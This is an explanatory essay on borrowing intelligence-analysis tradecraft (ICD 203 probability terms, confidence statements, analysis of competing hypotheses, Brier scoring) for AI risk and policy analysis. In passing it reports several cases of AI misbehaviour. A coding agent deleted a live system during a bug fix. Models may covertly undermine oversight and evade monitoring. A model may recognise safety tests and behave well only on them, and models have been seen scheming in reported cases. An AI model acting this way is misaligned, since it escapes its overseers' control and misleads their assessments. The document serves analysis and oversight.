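# Using intelligence-analysis standards and structured techniques in AI governance analysis

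## Where the standards come from and who proposes them for AI policy

Analytic tradecraft is the intelligence profession's term for the methods and standards its analysts use to reach and present judgments. In the United States, the central text is Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets the standards for analytic products at every intelligence agency. It dates from 2007 and took its present form in 2015. Analysts also learn structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step methods for writing out their reasoning so that others can check it. A small number of researchers think that people who forecast AI progress or analyse AI policy could use some of this craft. The appeal is that these people, like intelligence analysts, give advice based on thin evidence from interested parties, long before anyone can tell whether the advice was right.

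In Statecraft's *How to Be a Good Intelligence Analyst*, Rob Johnston, an anthropologist who started the CIA's Lessons Learned programme, describes the analyst's job as reading, thinking, writing, and rewriting when a manager sends the draft back. Policymakers set the questions, which range from "Whither China?" to whether a certain weapon is at a certain site. The available information seldom settles them. Linda Weissgold, then the CIA's head of analysis, called it "often contradictory and almost always incomplete" on a CIA podcast in 2023. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, says analysts inform decisions and make no policy recommendations, a rule that most people in a policy debate do not work under.

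### From Heuer's book to ICD 203

Much of the craft of intelligence analysis goes back to Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who thought analysts often erred because they mishandled the information they had, not only because they had too little. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) applied the experimental work of Daniel Kahneman and other psychologists to intelligence judgments. One way analysts mishandle information is through confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and overweight evidence for what one already believes.

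Johnston describes how analysts who move to a new desk begin by reading everything their colleagues have written on the subject, which they call the "analytic line". Anyone who departs from the line needs concrete reasons. This is sensible because the line is usually right, but the reading also trains newcomers to see the problem as their predecessors did.

Heuer and others devised simple techniques for correcting errors in reasoning. In analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), the analyst rates each item of evidence against several explanations and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. In a key assumptions check, the analyst lists what must be true for a judgment to hold and tests each item. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* collects such techniques for working analysts. Laboratory research supported the account of how people go wrong, but the techniques were closer to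 improvisations and may not correct the errors even if that account is right.

The standards followed two intelligence failures. The first was the failure to prevent the attacks of September 11, 2001. The second was the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the agencies' most formal type of joint product, which held that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the United States invaded in March 2003, inspectors found neither the stockpiles nor the programme. These failures led Congress to pass the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in 2004. The Act requires ODNI to assign a person or office to ensure that finished analysis is timely, objective, independent of politics and up to "the standards of proper analytic tradecraft". ODNI established its standards in 2007 and approved the current version of ICD 203 in January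 2015. The directive lists nine tradecraft standards, on matters such as source quality and uncertainty. ODNI staff evaluate hundreds of finished products, each agency runs its own reviews, and an ombuds hears analysts who think that politics has distorted their work.

James Marchio, in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026), traces many of the reforms to a period of intense experimentation between 1972 and 1976. Marchio, who led a rewrite of ICD 203 in 2014, finds that agencies in those years graded their own products, tried devil's advocacy after the 1973 Arab-Israeli war and argued over how to express uncertainty. Many of these initiatives then disappeared, and the agencies had to rediscover them after 2001.

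So the tradecraft is not settled enough for another field to simply adopt, and it is still under strain within the intelligence community. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief warns that analysts may come to treat the standards as a bureaucratic exercise with little connection to the mission. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, describes firings and clearance revocations that teach analysts to keep quiet, and checklists can't help when analysts are afraid to write down their judgments.

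### How far the two problems are alike

AI governance most closely resembles intelligence analysis in its sources. A few companies hold most of the evidence about advanced AI systems, and they have an interest in how others read it. Most of the data in *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of AI incidents, came from voluntary disclosure by developers. In one of its cases, Anthropic reported on July 30, 2026 that a set of incidents was mainly an operational failure, a fault in the setup around its models more than in the models' alignment. It reached this view partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. In September, a second Anthropic assessment concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased toward believing this. The explanation of why the system had acted therefore changed between the two documents, although the identification of the system did not. *Deviant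 Machines* accordingly gives separate confidence ratings for the actor and the cause.

An intelligence analyst would find this familiar. ODNI's *ICD 203* lists a source's access, motivation and possible bias among the things that analysts may need to describe, and the developers' reports call for exactly that treatment. (So do human sources of the older kind: Johnston tells of recordings in which Saddam Hussein's own generals lied to him.)

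Secrecy is another problem that AI governance shares with intelligence analysis. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) look at how much AI systems already speed up AI research. The best evidence would be internal productivity figures and logs of code changes, but AI companies hold that data. Outsiders must rely mostly on self-reports from researchers who have reasons to play up AI's contribution. Public tests can mislead too. OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote problems for it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score.

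Feedback comes late in both intelligence analysis and AI policy, but intelligence analysts get more of it. Johnston says that the CIA warned for ten years that Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, would fall, but could never have predicted the day. Mubarak did fall, and the Iraq estimate was tested within two years. Johnston also thinks that analysts get better after something like 10,000 cases, as they learn what to look for. AI policy has no comparable set of cases. Sarma and colleagues point out that no forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, has yet come due. They cite an older analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed. A forecaster who predicts next year's benchmark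 scores well may still predict AGI badly, and there is no track record on AGI to check.

AI also changes faster than a foreign army does, so a specialist's knowledge of it usually goes out of date sooner. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) attributes the lack of stable scientific consensus to the pace of technological change. Sarma and colleagues note that four leading laboratories released major new models within 25 days at the end of 2025.

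AI policy researchers also have less access to information than intelligence analysts, so techniques for sorting evidence give them less to work with. ICD 203 tells analysts to identify critical gaps in their information and to work with the people who run collection on ways to fill them. Those people can use satellites, intercepts and recruited agents. A researcher at a university or think tank who finds a gap can test the public models, read what the companies publish, interview people who may be under confidentiality agreements, or wait for a disclosure law.

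Intelligence analysis also differs from AI governance research in its rule against policy recommendations. AI governance papers commonly end with recommendations, and often the same people judge the risk and propose the remedy. ICD 203 is written for analysts who leave the remedy to a separate customer. Researchers who adopt the standards would have to separate their risk judgments from their recommendations within their own documents.

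AI policy analysts can still borrow from these standards. Participants at the *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference* (2020) found few common practices across intelligence agencies, companies and universities, but agreed that the concepts under ICD 203 apply in all of them. Analysts who work under the directive also already cover AI, which has a section in ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). The comparison suggests that the habits of describing and weighing sources should carry over better than any promise of greater accuracy, because AI policy has so few outcomes to check that promise against.

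### Who recommends what, and how explicitly

There are very few explicit proposals to use these methods on AI questions, three at a generous count. One 2026 paper names the main techniques and recommends them for analyzing AI risk. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, has a scale of warning levels for loss of control, and a post on the discussion forum LessWrong makes a case for ACH.

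*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), from a taskforce at Arcadia Impact, examines how outsiders might use public information to detect AI systems that operate beyond human control. Bollinger and colleagues start from the CIA primer's description of analysts who see what they expect and dismiss what does not fit. They think AI risk analysis is especially prone to this fault. It relies mainly on laboratory tools, such as benchmarks and alignment evaluations, and the assumption that laboratory results carry over to real deployments should itself be tested.

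Their example is a December 2025 incident in which an Amazon Web Services coding agent was given a routine bug to fix, decided it would be most efficient to delete and rebuild the live system, and caused a 13-hour outage. For the general problem, they point to key assumptions checks, ACH and red teams (groups whose task is to attack a position). They value all of these for the habit of asking what would change one's mind.

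The argument is reasonable, but it rests on analogy. Bollinger and colleagues worked for twelve weeks from a literature review and 14 expert interviews. Such evidence can show that practitioners find an idea plausible, but not that it improves anyone's judgment. Most of their analysis uses a different tool, the Diamond Model, which cybersecurity analysts use to profile an intruder by its capabilities, infrastructure and victims. They call their frameworks exploratory.

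Some AI researchers reason in a similar way without using the same terms. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of publicly reported cases in which AI systems seemed to deceive or defy their users, scores each report out of nine and counts those scoring at least five as incidents. A score of five requires clear evidence, such as a transcript or a screenshot, and mundane explanations must be less plausible than scheming. This method compares rival hypotheses, but it produces a single score, whereas ACH would assess every item of evidence against every explanation.

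The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues carries more institutional weight but is less explicit. It reviews methods for predicting AGI and finds that all of them now give earlier estimates than before. The latest large expert survey put the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task at 2047, 13 years earlier than a survey from the previous year, while prediction markets and models of computing power centre on the 2030s. Sarma and colleagues rate the shift toward earlier dates as a robust signal, but any particular date as a weak one.

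They criticize the influential models most strongly. Single teams or individuals typically build these models, and some inputs, such as the computing capacity of the human brain, are uncertain by orders of magnitude. Outside researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. One of the report's eight recommendations is therefore that these models should receive adversarial scrutiny comparable to that in "climate modeling, intelligence forecasting, or macroeconomic projection". Institutions independent of the companies whose future is at issue would red-team the core assumptions, publish sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with outcomes as they arrive.

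Intelligence is one of three comparisons in a single sentence, and the recommendation concerns scrutiny in general, so reading it as a call for AI forecasters to adopt ICD 203 would overstate it. Language models drafted most of the report's text under human direction, and humans checked the citations. Sarma and colleagues present the report as a synthesis, not a systematic review.

Two policy institutes recommend something close to a key assumptions check. *AI Governance at the Frontier*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), derives the assumptions on which AI governance proposals depend, so that policymakers can see where the proposals really disagree. Chatham House, the British foreign affairs institute, advises AI policymakers to ask whose interests an assumption serves and to explore alternatives.

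The vocabulary can also mislead, because the same term can cover different techniques. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for "structured analytical techniques" and notes that AI risk assessment makes little use of them. It lists scenario analysis, the probabilistic risk assessment used in the nuclear and aerospace industries, and cause-and-effect diagrams, but not ACH.

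Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on existential risk from AI, recommends scenario planning on the grounds that prediction has a poor record. AI experts' answers change with the wording of the question. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, forecasts on the platform Metaculus barely beat chance. In a later tournament, superforecasters (people with the best records in forecasting contests) and subject experts debated existential risk for months, but their views on AI did not converge.

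Scenario planners therefore start from the uncertainties. They choose a few important features of the future, give each a few possible values, and ask how a strategy would fare under each combination. Three timelines for AGI and three levels of difficulty for making AI safe produce nine scenarios. The combinations matter because a planner might generally prefer slow progress but prefer fast progress if safety turned out to be easy.

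Scenario planning quickly produces more combinations than people can examine. One study in Convergence Analysis's review has 486 combinations, and another has more than 15 million. An expert survey helped reduce the second study's combinations to four, but this reintroduced the expert forecasts that scenario planning was supposed to avoid. Intelligence analysts use a similar method, alternative futures analysis, but Convergence Analysis presents scenario planning as a complement to forecasting and does not base its case on intelligence practice.

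This audience has also encountered the Iraq case in *New problem profile*, by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good. The profile uses the case to argue for better decision-making in institutions generally, not specifically in AI. According to the profile, the agencies called it "highly probable" that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and policymakers took this to mean near-certainty when it could equally have meant 80 or 70 percent. It also raises the possibility that the government had already decided to invade and that this decision shaped the intelligence. Analysts can fix an ambiguous phrase by giving a number, but better analytic technique would have done little if the government had already made up its mind.

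AI strategy researchers also have a competing source of methods. For some years, advice for people writing very long reports on questions such as when transformative AI will arrive has recommended reasoning transparency, which means telling readers what the writer believes, how confidently, and how the writer came to believe it. This advice also recommends the habits of superforecasters, who put explicit probabilities on their expectations and track their accuracy. Reasoning transparency overlaps heavily with ICD 203. Unlike most structured techniques, forecasting can be tested against the forecaster's record, although that test is a long way off for the largest AI questions.

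Most writing on ICD 203 and AI concerns matters other than AI policy analysis. The Belfer Center's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) deals with the use of AI tools inside intelligence agencies and urges an update of the directive to clarify who owns the resulting analysis. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) turns the directive's standards into a scorecard for AI systems. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) comes closest to merging forecasting with intelligence tradecraft. It argues that forecasting methods and structured analytic techniques work better in combination, but it is written for government analysts and national security practitioners.

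## Stating a judgment by the ICD 203 standards

ICD 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets five standards for every analytic product. The product must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, based on all available sources, and consistent with nine more detailed tradecraft standards. Agencies must train their analysts in these standards every year. Political independence would probably be the hardest requirement for AI policy researchers, because it rules out judgments shaped by a preference for a particular policy, and some of their employers exist to promote one. The tradecraft standards are more practical, and reviewers use them to grade finished products.

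### The nine tradecraft standards

Analysts have to describe their sources well enough for a reader to judge them. Besides access and motive, ODNI lists the age of the information, its completeness and the possibility of deliberate deception. It also encourages a source summary statement, a short passage that describes the strengths and weaknesses of the evidence as a whole and identifies the sources most important to the main judgments. Footnotes don't provide this overview, so a reader of an AI policy paper with 200 footnotes may be unable to tell that its main conclusion depends on two company blog posts.

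Analysts also have to distinguish information from assumptions and judgments. ODNI defines an assumption as something the analyst supposes in order to frame or support an argument, and a judgment as a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused all 500 harmful requests in a test. The refusals are information. "The model will behave the same way with real users" is an assumption, and "the model is safe to release" is a judgment. If the whole argument depends on an assumption, or if an assumption fills a gap in the evidence, the analyst has to state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. Where appropriate, the analyst also names indicators, which are observations that would change the judgment.

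Another standard requires analysts to assess plausible alternatives to their main hypothesis. ODNI considers this most important when uncertainty is large or when an improbable event would have a large impact, and both are true of catastrophic AI risk. The directive doesn't prescribe a method, but ACH is one option.

Under the standards on relevance and argument, an analyst should address the implications for the customer, put the main message up front, support it with evidence and acknowledge significant evidence against it. Relevance is harder to judge at a think tank, because its readers often have not asked it a question.

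Analysts must also explain how a judgment compares with what they published before, and what new information or reasoning changed it. Anthropic did some of this in August 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. (Misalignment means that a model's behaviour or aims depart from what its developer intended.)

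The rating is harder to compare with earlier ones. Anthropic also called the risk very low in a 2025 report, but that report was about sabotage by two older models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined it in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A reader comparing the ratings therefore has to work out whether the evidence changed, or only the models and the question. In March 2026, METR made a smaller change easier to follow. It had reviewed two successive versions of another Anthropic report, and METR (2026) published both reviews with an appendix on the differences between them.

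Analysts can't guarantee accuracy, so under the accuracy standard ODNI asks them to make difficult judgments even at the risk of being wrong. It also asks them to state the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome clearly enough that someone can check the judgment later. The remaining standard is to use charts, maps or tables where they would convey something better than text.

### Likelihood and confidence

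The standard on uncertainty is the most detailed. An analyst who expresses likelihood in words has to use one of two sets of terms, both tied to the same seven probability ranges.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
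| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

ODNI strongly discourages mixing the two sets of terms, and a product that does so must carry a disclaimer. In this table, "highly probable," the phrase that caused trouble in the Iraq estimate, means 80 to 95 percent. With the table, policymakers could have looked up that range, though they could still have misread the phrase.

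The scale stops at 1 percent, a weakness that matters more for AI than for most intelligence questions. An analyst who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this year at 4 percent can write "almost no chance", but the scale has no term for 0.1 percent, which is forty times lower. For catastrophic risks, this difference could decide whether an expensive precaution is worthwhile, so the analyst should give the number.

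At least one official body already uses a comparable scale for AI. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre follows the British government's probability yardstick, which also has seven steps, in its assessments of how AI affects cyber threats. In January 2024, the centre judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, meaning a probability of about 95 percent or more. The British and American scales do not match exactly. "Unlikely" means 25 to 35 percent on the British scale and 20 to 45 percent on the American one, and the British "realistic possibility" (40 to 50 percent) has no American equivalent.

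AI companies use similar words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August report that contained the new rating, calls some claims "unlikely", some "very unlikely" and some "somewhat unlikely". The last phrase is not on the ODNI scale. The report also describes expected harm as "low". Expected harm depends on both how probable an outcome is and how bad it would be, so nobody can translate "low" into one of the scale's seven probability ranges without knowing how much harm Anthropic had in mind.

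Confidence, unlike likelihood, describes how good the basis for a judgment is, including the amount and quality of the evidence, the logic, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. Someone who has flipped a coin a thousand times and seen about 500 heads can say with high confidence that the chance of heads on the next flip is 50 percent. Someone who has just got a coin from a street magician might also say 50 percent, but with low confidence, and ten heads in a row would change that estimate a lot.

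To avoid confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. For example, "We have low confidence that the model will sabotage safety research" could mean that sabotage is improbable, or that the evidence is too poor to tell. More testing would add little if sabotage is improbable and the evidence is good, but it may be the best use of money if the evidence is poor. Two sentences remove the ambiguity: "The model is unlikely to sabotage safety research. Our confidence is low, because only the developer has tested it."

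### METR's review as a worked example

A METR review from October 2026 shows how much of this an AI assessment may already contain. It examines the argument in Anthropic's August report that catastrophic risk from misalignment was low for the models the company had on July 15, 2026. The concern is that a model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them, or with the organisation's decisions, in a way that makes later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic's central claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that would catch them. Much else depends on this claim. Anthropic has not seen serious misconduct, which is good evidence that there is little of it if the models cannot hide it, but much weaker evidence if they can.

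In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. The table compares their position with wording an analyst might use under ICD 203. The right-hand column, including the percentage and the date, is hypothetical and not METR's.

| Element | Position of Jurkovic and colleagues | Hypothetical ICD 203 wording |
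|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | The risk was low, as a best guess. | "There is almost no chance (1–5%) that misalignment in these models will lead to a catastrophe by the end of 2027." |
| Confidence | Anthropic's report is far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and its methods might not detect a higher risk. | "Our confidence in this judgment is low." |
| Source limits | The review draws only on Anthropic's internal report and is relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact it, but made no redactions. | "We rely on one document, by the company whose models are at issue, and have not checked it against other evidence." |
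| Key assumption | The risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, less because of safeguards or alignment training. | "We assume that Anthropic's tests would have revealed a model capable of causing a catastrophe." |
| What would change the judgment | Examples missing from the public version suggest that Anthropic's monitoring is weaker than public evidence indicates. | "We would raise our estimate if a model evaded monitoring for weeks, or if Anthropic began to use a much more capable model." |

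The original already had most of the content. The hypothetical version adds a probability, a deadline and a list of things to watch for. The analyst must also choose a confidence level, and that choice is debatable. METR agreed mainly because of limited capabilities, and even a badly misaligned model poses little risk if it cannot do much harm. An analyst who trusted the evidence on capabilities could therefore write "moderate". But METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, which is a reason to stay with "low".

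The key assumption affects how long the judgment will hold. If the risk were low because of good safeguards, it might stay low for somewhat stronger models, but a judgment that depends on limited capabilities may not hold for the next model. Someone who remembers only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this.

Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the August report, so their evidence did not include Anthropic's September reassessment of the cybersecurity incidents. The review was therefore partly out of date when it appeared, and problems like this are why ODNI's list includes the age of information. METR did disclose the conditions under which it wrote the review, so readers can take them into account. It stated that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, that Anthropic asked for minor changes of wording, and that no conclusions changed.

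In November METR reviewed another part of the same Anthropic report with much better access, including extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but found it "plausible" that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. "Plausible" is not on the ODNI scale, and readers could reasonably take it to mean anything from 10 to 60 percent. If crossing the threshold is supposed to trigger further precautions, that range is too wide to be very useful.

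### Whether reviewers can apply the standards consistently

A standard is of limited use for quality control if two reviewers of the same document reach different verdicts. A University of Melbourne experiment, published in 2019 and funded by ODNI's research arm, tested whether graders would agree. Fifteen people with experience marking essays, all of whom held or were pursuing advanced humanities degrees, graded 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems. They used a slightly reworded version of ODNI's scoring guide that left out the standard on explaining change, which didn't apply to one-off problems. After two hours of training and practice, they worked alone for four days.

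The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which runs from 0 to 1. By the usual convention, a value below 0.40 is poor, 0.60 or above is good, and 0.75 or above is excellent. A single rater's scores had a reliability of 0.37. Averaging the scores of two raters raised it to 0.50, three raters to 0.61, and all fifteen to 0.90. The standard on visuals caused much of the disagreement. Without it, the average of three raters' scores reached 0.76, about as reliable as the average from six raters using the full guide.

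Some of the raters' complaints would apply to any checklist. They felt that the guide gave credit for headings and neatly separated information even when the content was weak, and one recalled a report that scored very well without addressing the question. Another noticed that a report could get a "fair" for stating a probability without explaining it, but lose marks for explaining it badly. An analyst writing to score well on such a guide might explain less.

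These raters were new to the standards, and experienced reviewers might agree more often. But each problem came with all the information needed to solve it, and real problems, which are harder, might produce more disagreement. An AI policy institute that wants to grade its papers this way would need to average the scores of at least three reviewers working separately, rather than rely on one senior colleague with a checklist.

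Consistency does not show that the standards lead to correct judgments, because reviewers could agree perfectly about a well-argued report that turns out to be wrong. Even the accuracy section of ODNI's guide does not test whether a judgment was correct. Reviewers use it to rate whether a judgment is unclear, conditioned (it holds only if something else does) or unconditioned, which they can do without knowing what happened. In the experiment, these accuracy scores also had little relation to the scores on the other standards.

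### Scoring probabilities against outcomes

The obvious remedy is to record probabilities and compare them with what happened. *Improving Intelligence Analysis With Decision Science* recommends that agencies do this regularly and quantitatively. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman found that many people in the intelligence community resisted the idea and preferred critical review by colleagues, much like the review the raters in Melbourne did.

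The usual measure is the Brier score. For each forecast, one takes the probability as a number between 0 and 1, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the result. The score is the average over all forecasts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the analyst gave to event $i$, $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and $N$ is the number of forecasts. A lower score is better. Suppose an analyst gives an 80 percent chance that a certain AI law will pass this year, a 30 percent chance that a certain developer will delay its next model, and a 60 percent chance that a regulator will open an investigation. The law passes, and neither of the other events happens. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, and their average is about 0.16. That is better than the 0.25 the analyst would have scored by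 saying 50 percent every time, although three forecasts are far too few to show skill. Because the errors are squared, a confident mistake raises the score sharply. If the analyst had given the investigation a 95 percent chance, its squared error would have been 0.90 instead of 0.36.

Verbal probabilities are harder to score than numbers. "Likely" covers 55 to 80 percent, so if the event happens, the squared error could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.20. In a National Academies publication, the psychologist Barbara Mellers questions whether seven levels of probability are fine enough. She draws a comparison with the steam engine, whose inventors needed a micrometer to see whether a small design change had helped. Without a numerical measure of accuracy, she argues, the agencies will be unable to tell whether new analytic tools and training work. Structured techniques are subject to the same problem,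 as is anyone who wants to use them in AI policy.

After interviews with many current and former national security officials, Perry World House (2022), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, recommended explicit percentages for all statements of likelihood, a platform that combines many people's forecasts, and tradecraft guidelines that include probabilities and forecasts. US intelligence agencies sponsored crowd forecasting from 2010 to 2020, but *A Case Study of Crowdsourcing in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that they struggled to work the results into their analytic products systematically.

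In their May 2026 RAND paper, Stebbins and colleagues propose adding forecasting to the methods analysts already use, such as scenario planning and red teams. Forecasting would support these methods with probabilistic reasoning, ways of quantifying uncertainty and better-designed questions. The better questions are probably the most useful addition for AI policy. Forecasts on "Will advanced AI escape human control?" can't be scored, whereas "Will a developer publicly report before July 2027 that one of its models ran outside the company's control for more than a week?" has a deadline and a fairly clear answer. An analyst could attach several such questions to a scenario to see which way events are moving. Combining the methods in this way has not yet been shown to make analysts more accurate.

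Scoring would help least with the judgment in the METR example. If no catastrophe occurs by the end of 2027, a forecast of 1 percent scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 5 percent scores 0.0025. That difference is tiny, and one outcome is almost no evidence of which forecast was better. An evaluator who wants a track record on misalignment would have to forecast smaller, more frequent events, such as a higher rating in the next risk report or an outside tester finding a way around a company's monitoring. A good record on those would be some reason to trust the evaluator's forecasts of catastrophe, though the smaller events might depend on different things.

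## Analysis of competing hypotheses

ACH is a well-known way to meet ICD 203's requirement for alternatives to the main hypothesis. Heuer assembled the 1999 book from articles written for internal use at the CIA between 1978 and 1986. Its chapter on the method, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls ACH a "surprisingly effective, proven process" and recommends it for controversial issues, where analysts may want to leave a record of what they considered. ACH provides that record in a table that anyone can check. The word "proven" is harder to defend, because almost all the experiments came later and most of them found little or no benefit.

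### The eight steps

This example and all its numbers are invented. Suppose a developer trains a new version of its model, and the model's rate of misbehavior on a published safety test falls sharply. A policy analyst wants to know why. The analyst follows the steps that Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) gave to a group of British intelligence analysts in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*.

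1. List all the possible hypotheses, which should exclude one another. The analyst has three: training fixed the tendency to misbehave (H1), the model recognizes the test and behaves well only when it does (H2), or the test leaked into the training data and the model learned the expected answers (H3).
2. List the evidence, including the absence of things one would expect to see if a hypothesis were true. The analyst has the fall itself, a smaller fall on newly written tests, and few signs in the model's written reasoning that it recognizes tests.
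3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Go through it row by row and mark each item as consistent (C), inconsistent (I) or not applicable. Especially strong evidence can get a double mark.
4. Delete the items that don't help to tell the hypotheses apart, and reconsider the list of hypotheses. This leaves the diagnostic evidence, which is more probable under one hypothesis than under another. The sharp fall is equally probable under all three hypotheses, so it goes, even though it is the result most people will quote.
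5. Count the inconsistent marks. The hypothesis with the fewest is tentatively the most likely. H3 has none, while H1 and H2 have one each.
6. Test how much the ranking depends on a few critical items. If the new tests are harder than the old one, a smaller fall would be unsurprising even if the training had worked. H1 would then lose its inconsistent mark and tie with H3.
7. Report how likely the hypotheses are relative to one another, and why the others lost.
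8. Name future observations that would support or weaken the conclusion. A copy of the test in the training data would support H3, and a thorough search that found no copy would count against it.

In the matrix below, each number is the analyst's estimate of how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. ACH doesn't require these numbers, and its instructions define "consistent" only vaguely. Here, an item of evidence counts as inconsistent with a hypothesis if that probability is below 0.5.

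| Evidence | H1: training fixed it | H2: model recognizes the test | H3: test leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp fall on the published test (deleted in step 4) | 0.8 (C) | 0.8 (C) | 0.8 (C) |
| Smaller fall on newly written tests | 0.2 (I) | 0.5 (C) | 0.8 (C) |
| Few signs of test recognition | 0.7 (C) | 0.2 (I) | 0.7 (C) |
| Inconsistent marks | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Some versions also adjust the scores for credibility. In the version that Dhami and colleagues describe, an inconsistent item scores 1 point and a highly inconsistent one scores 2. High credibility adds 0.4 or 0.8 points, and low credibility subtracts 0.3 or 0.6.

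### Why ACH counts only the evidence against

Confirmation bias is a problem because evidence that fits a favored explanation often fits its rivals just as well. A developer that believes in its training methods will see the sharp fall as a sign that the methods worked, but a leak would have produced the same fall. Heuer's closing chapter, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, therefore advises analysts to pay particular attention to evidence that makes a hypothesis less likely. It also warns that a conclusion may rest more on assumptions than on evidence.

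This is good advice, but the counting rule goes further and discards the supporting evidence altogether. A hypothesis with four strong pieces of evidence for it and one against ranks below a hypothesis with no evidence either way. The rule resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that scientists can refute a general law but never prove it. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but a single observation seldom refutes a claim about a particular event. A disappointing result on new tests makes it less likely that the training worked, but good results elsewhere could outweigh that result.

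### ACH and Bayes' rule

On LessWrong, Abram Demski, in *Bayes’ Law is About Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, gives a more general reason for comparing hypotheses. Bayes' rule is the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(H_i)\,P(E \mid H_i)}{\sum_j P(H_j)\,P(E \mid H_j)}$$

$P(H_i)$ is the prior, the probability of hypothesis $i$ before seeing the evidence, and $P(E \mid H_i)$ is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. The denominator sums over every hypothesis, so calculating the probability of one explanation requires considering how well the others predict the same evidence. Textbooks often write the denominator as $P(E)$, which hides this. Demski thinks Heuer's grid is a rough way to make this comparison, and that comparing conclusions with alternatives helps people notice their own assumptions. Demski's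 only evidence that the habit is useful is a personal estimate that it once saved a month or two of work.

Demski also points out two faults in the grid. It has no place for the prior, and it encourages people to ask whether evidence and hypothesis are "compatible" when they should ask how probable the evidence is under the hypothesis. That is different from how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence. For example, a model that recognized the test would probably do well on it, but a good score doesn't make it probable that the model recognized the test.

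Leaving out the prior can change the result. Suppose the analyst initially gave H1 a probability of 0.7, H2 0.2 and H3 0.1, believing that such training usually works and leaks are rare.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of the three items | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.7 | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.112 | 0.0784 | 56% |
| H2 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.080 | 0.0160 | 11% |
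| H3 | 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.448 | 0.0448 | 32% |

The products add up to 0.1392, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. ACH ranks the leak first, but by Bayes' rule the training probably worked. The evidence favors the leak over successful training by 4 to 1 (0.448 against 0.112), but the priors favor successful training by 7 to 1. With equal priors, the leak (H3) would have a probability of 70 percent, and the two methods would agree.

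The multiplication assumes that the items are independent, meaning that once we know which hypothesis is true, knowing one item doesn't help us predict the others. Suppose the analyst adds a second set of new tests, by the same authors, with the same result. Treating it as independent would raise H3 to about 60 percent and lower H1 to 26 percent. But if the second set is nearly a copy of the first, it should hardly change the probabilities. ACH has the same problem, since a repeated row adds a repeated mark. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) cites an experiment in which ACH users tended to rate two perfectly correlated items as if they were independent, a tendency that grew stronger when the overlap was made more obvious.

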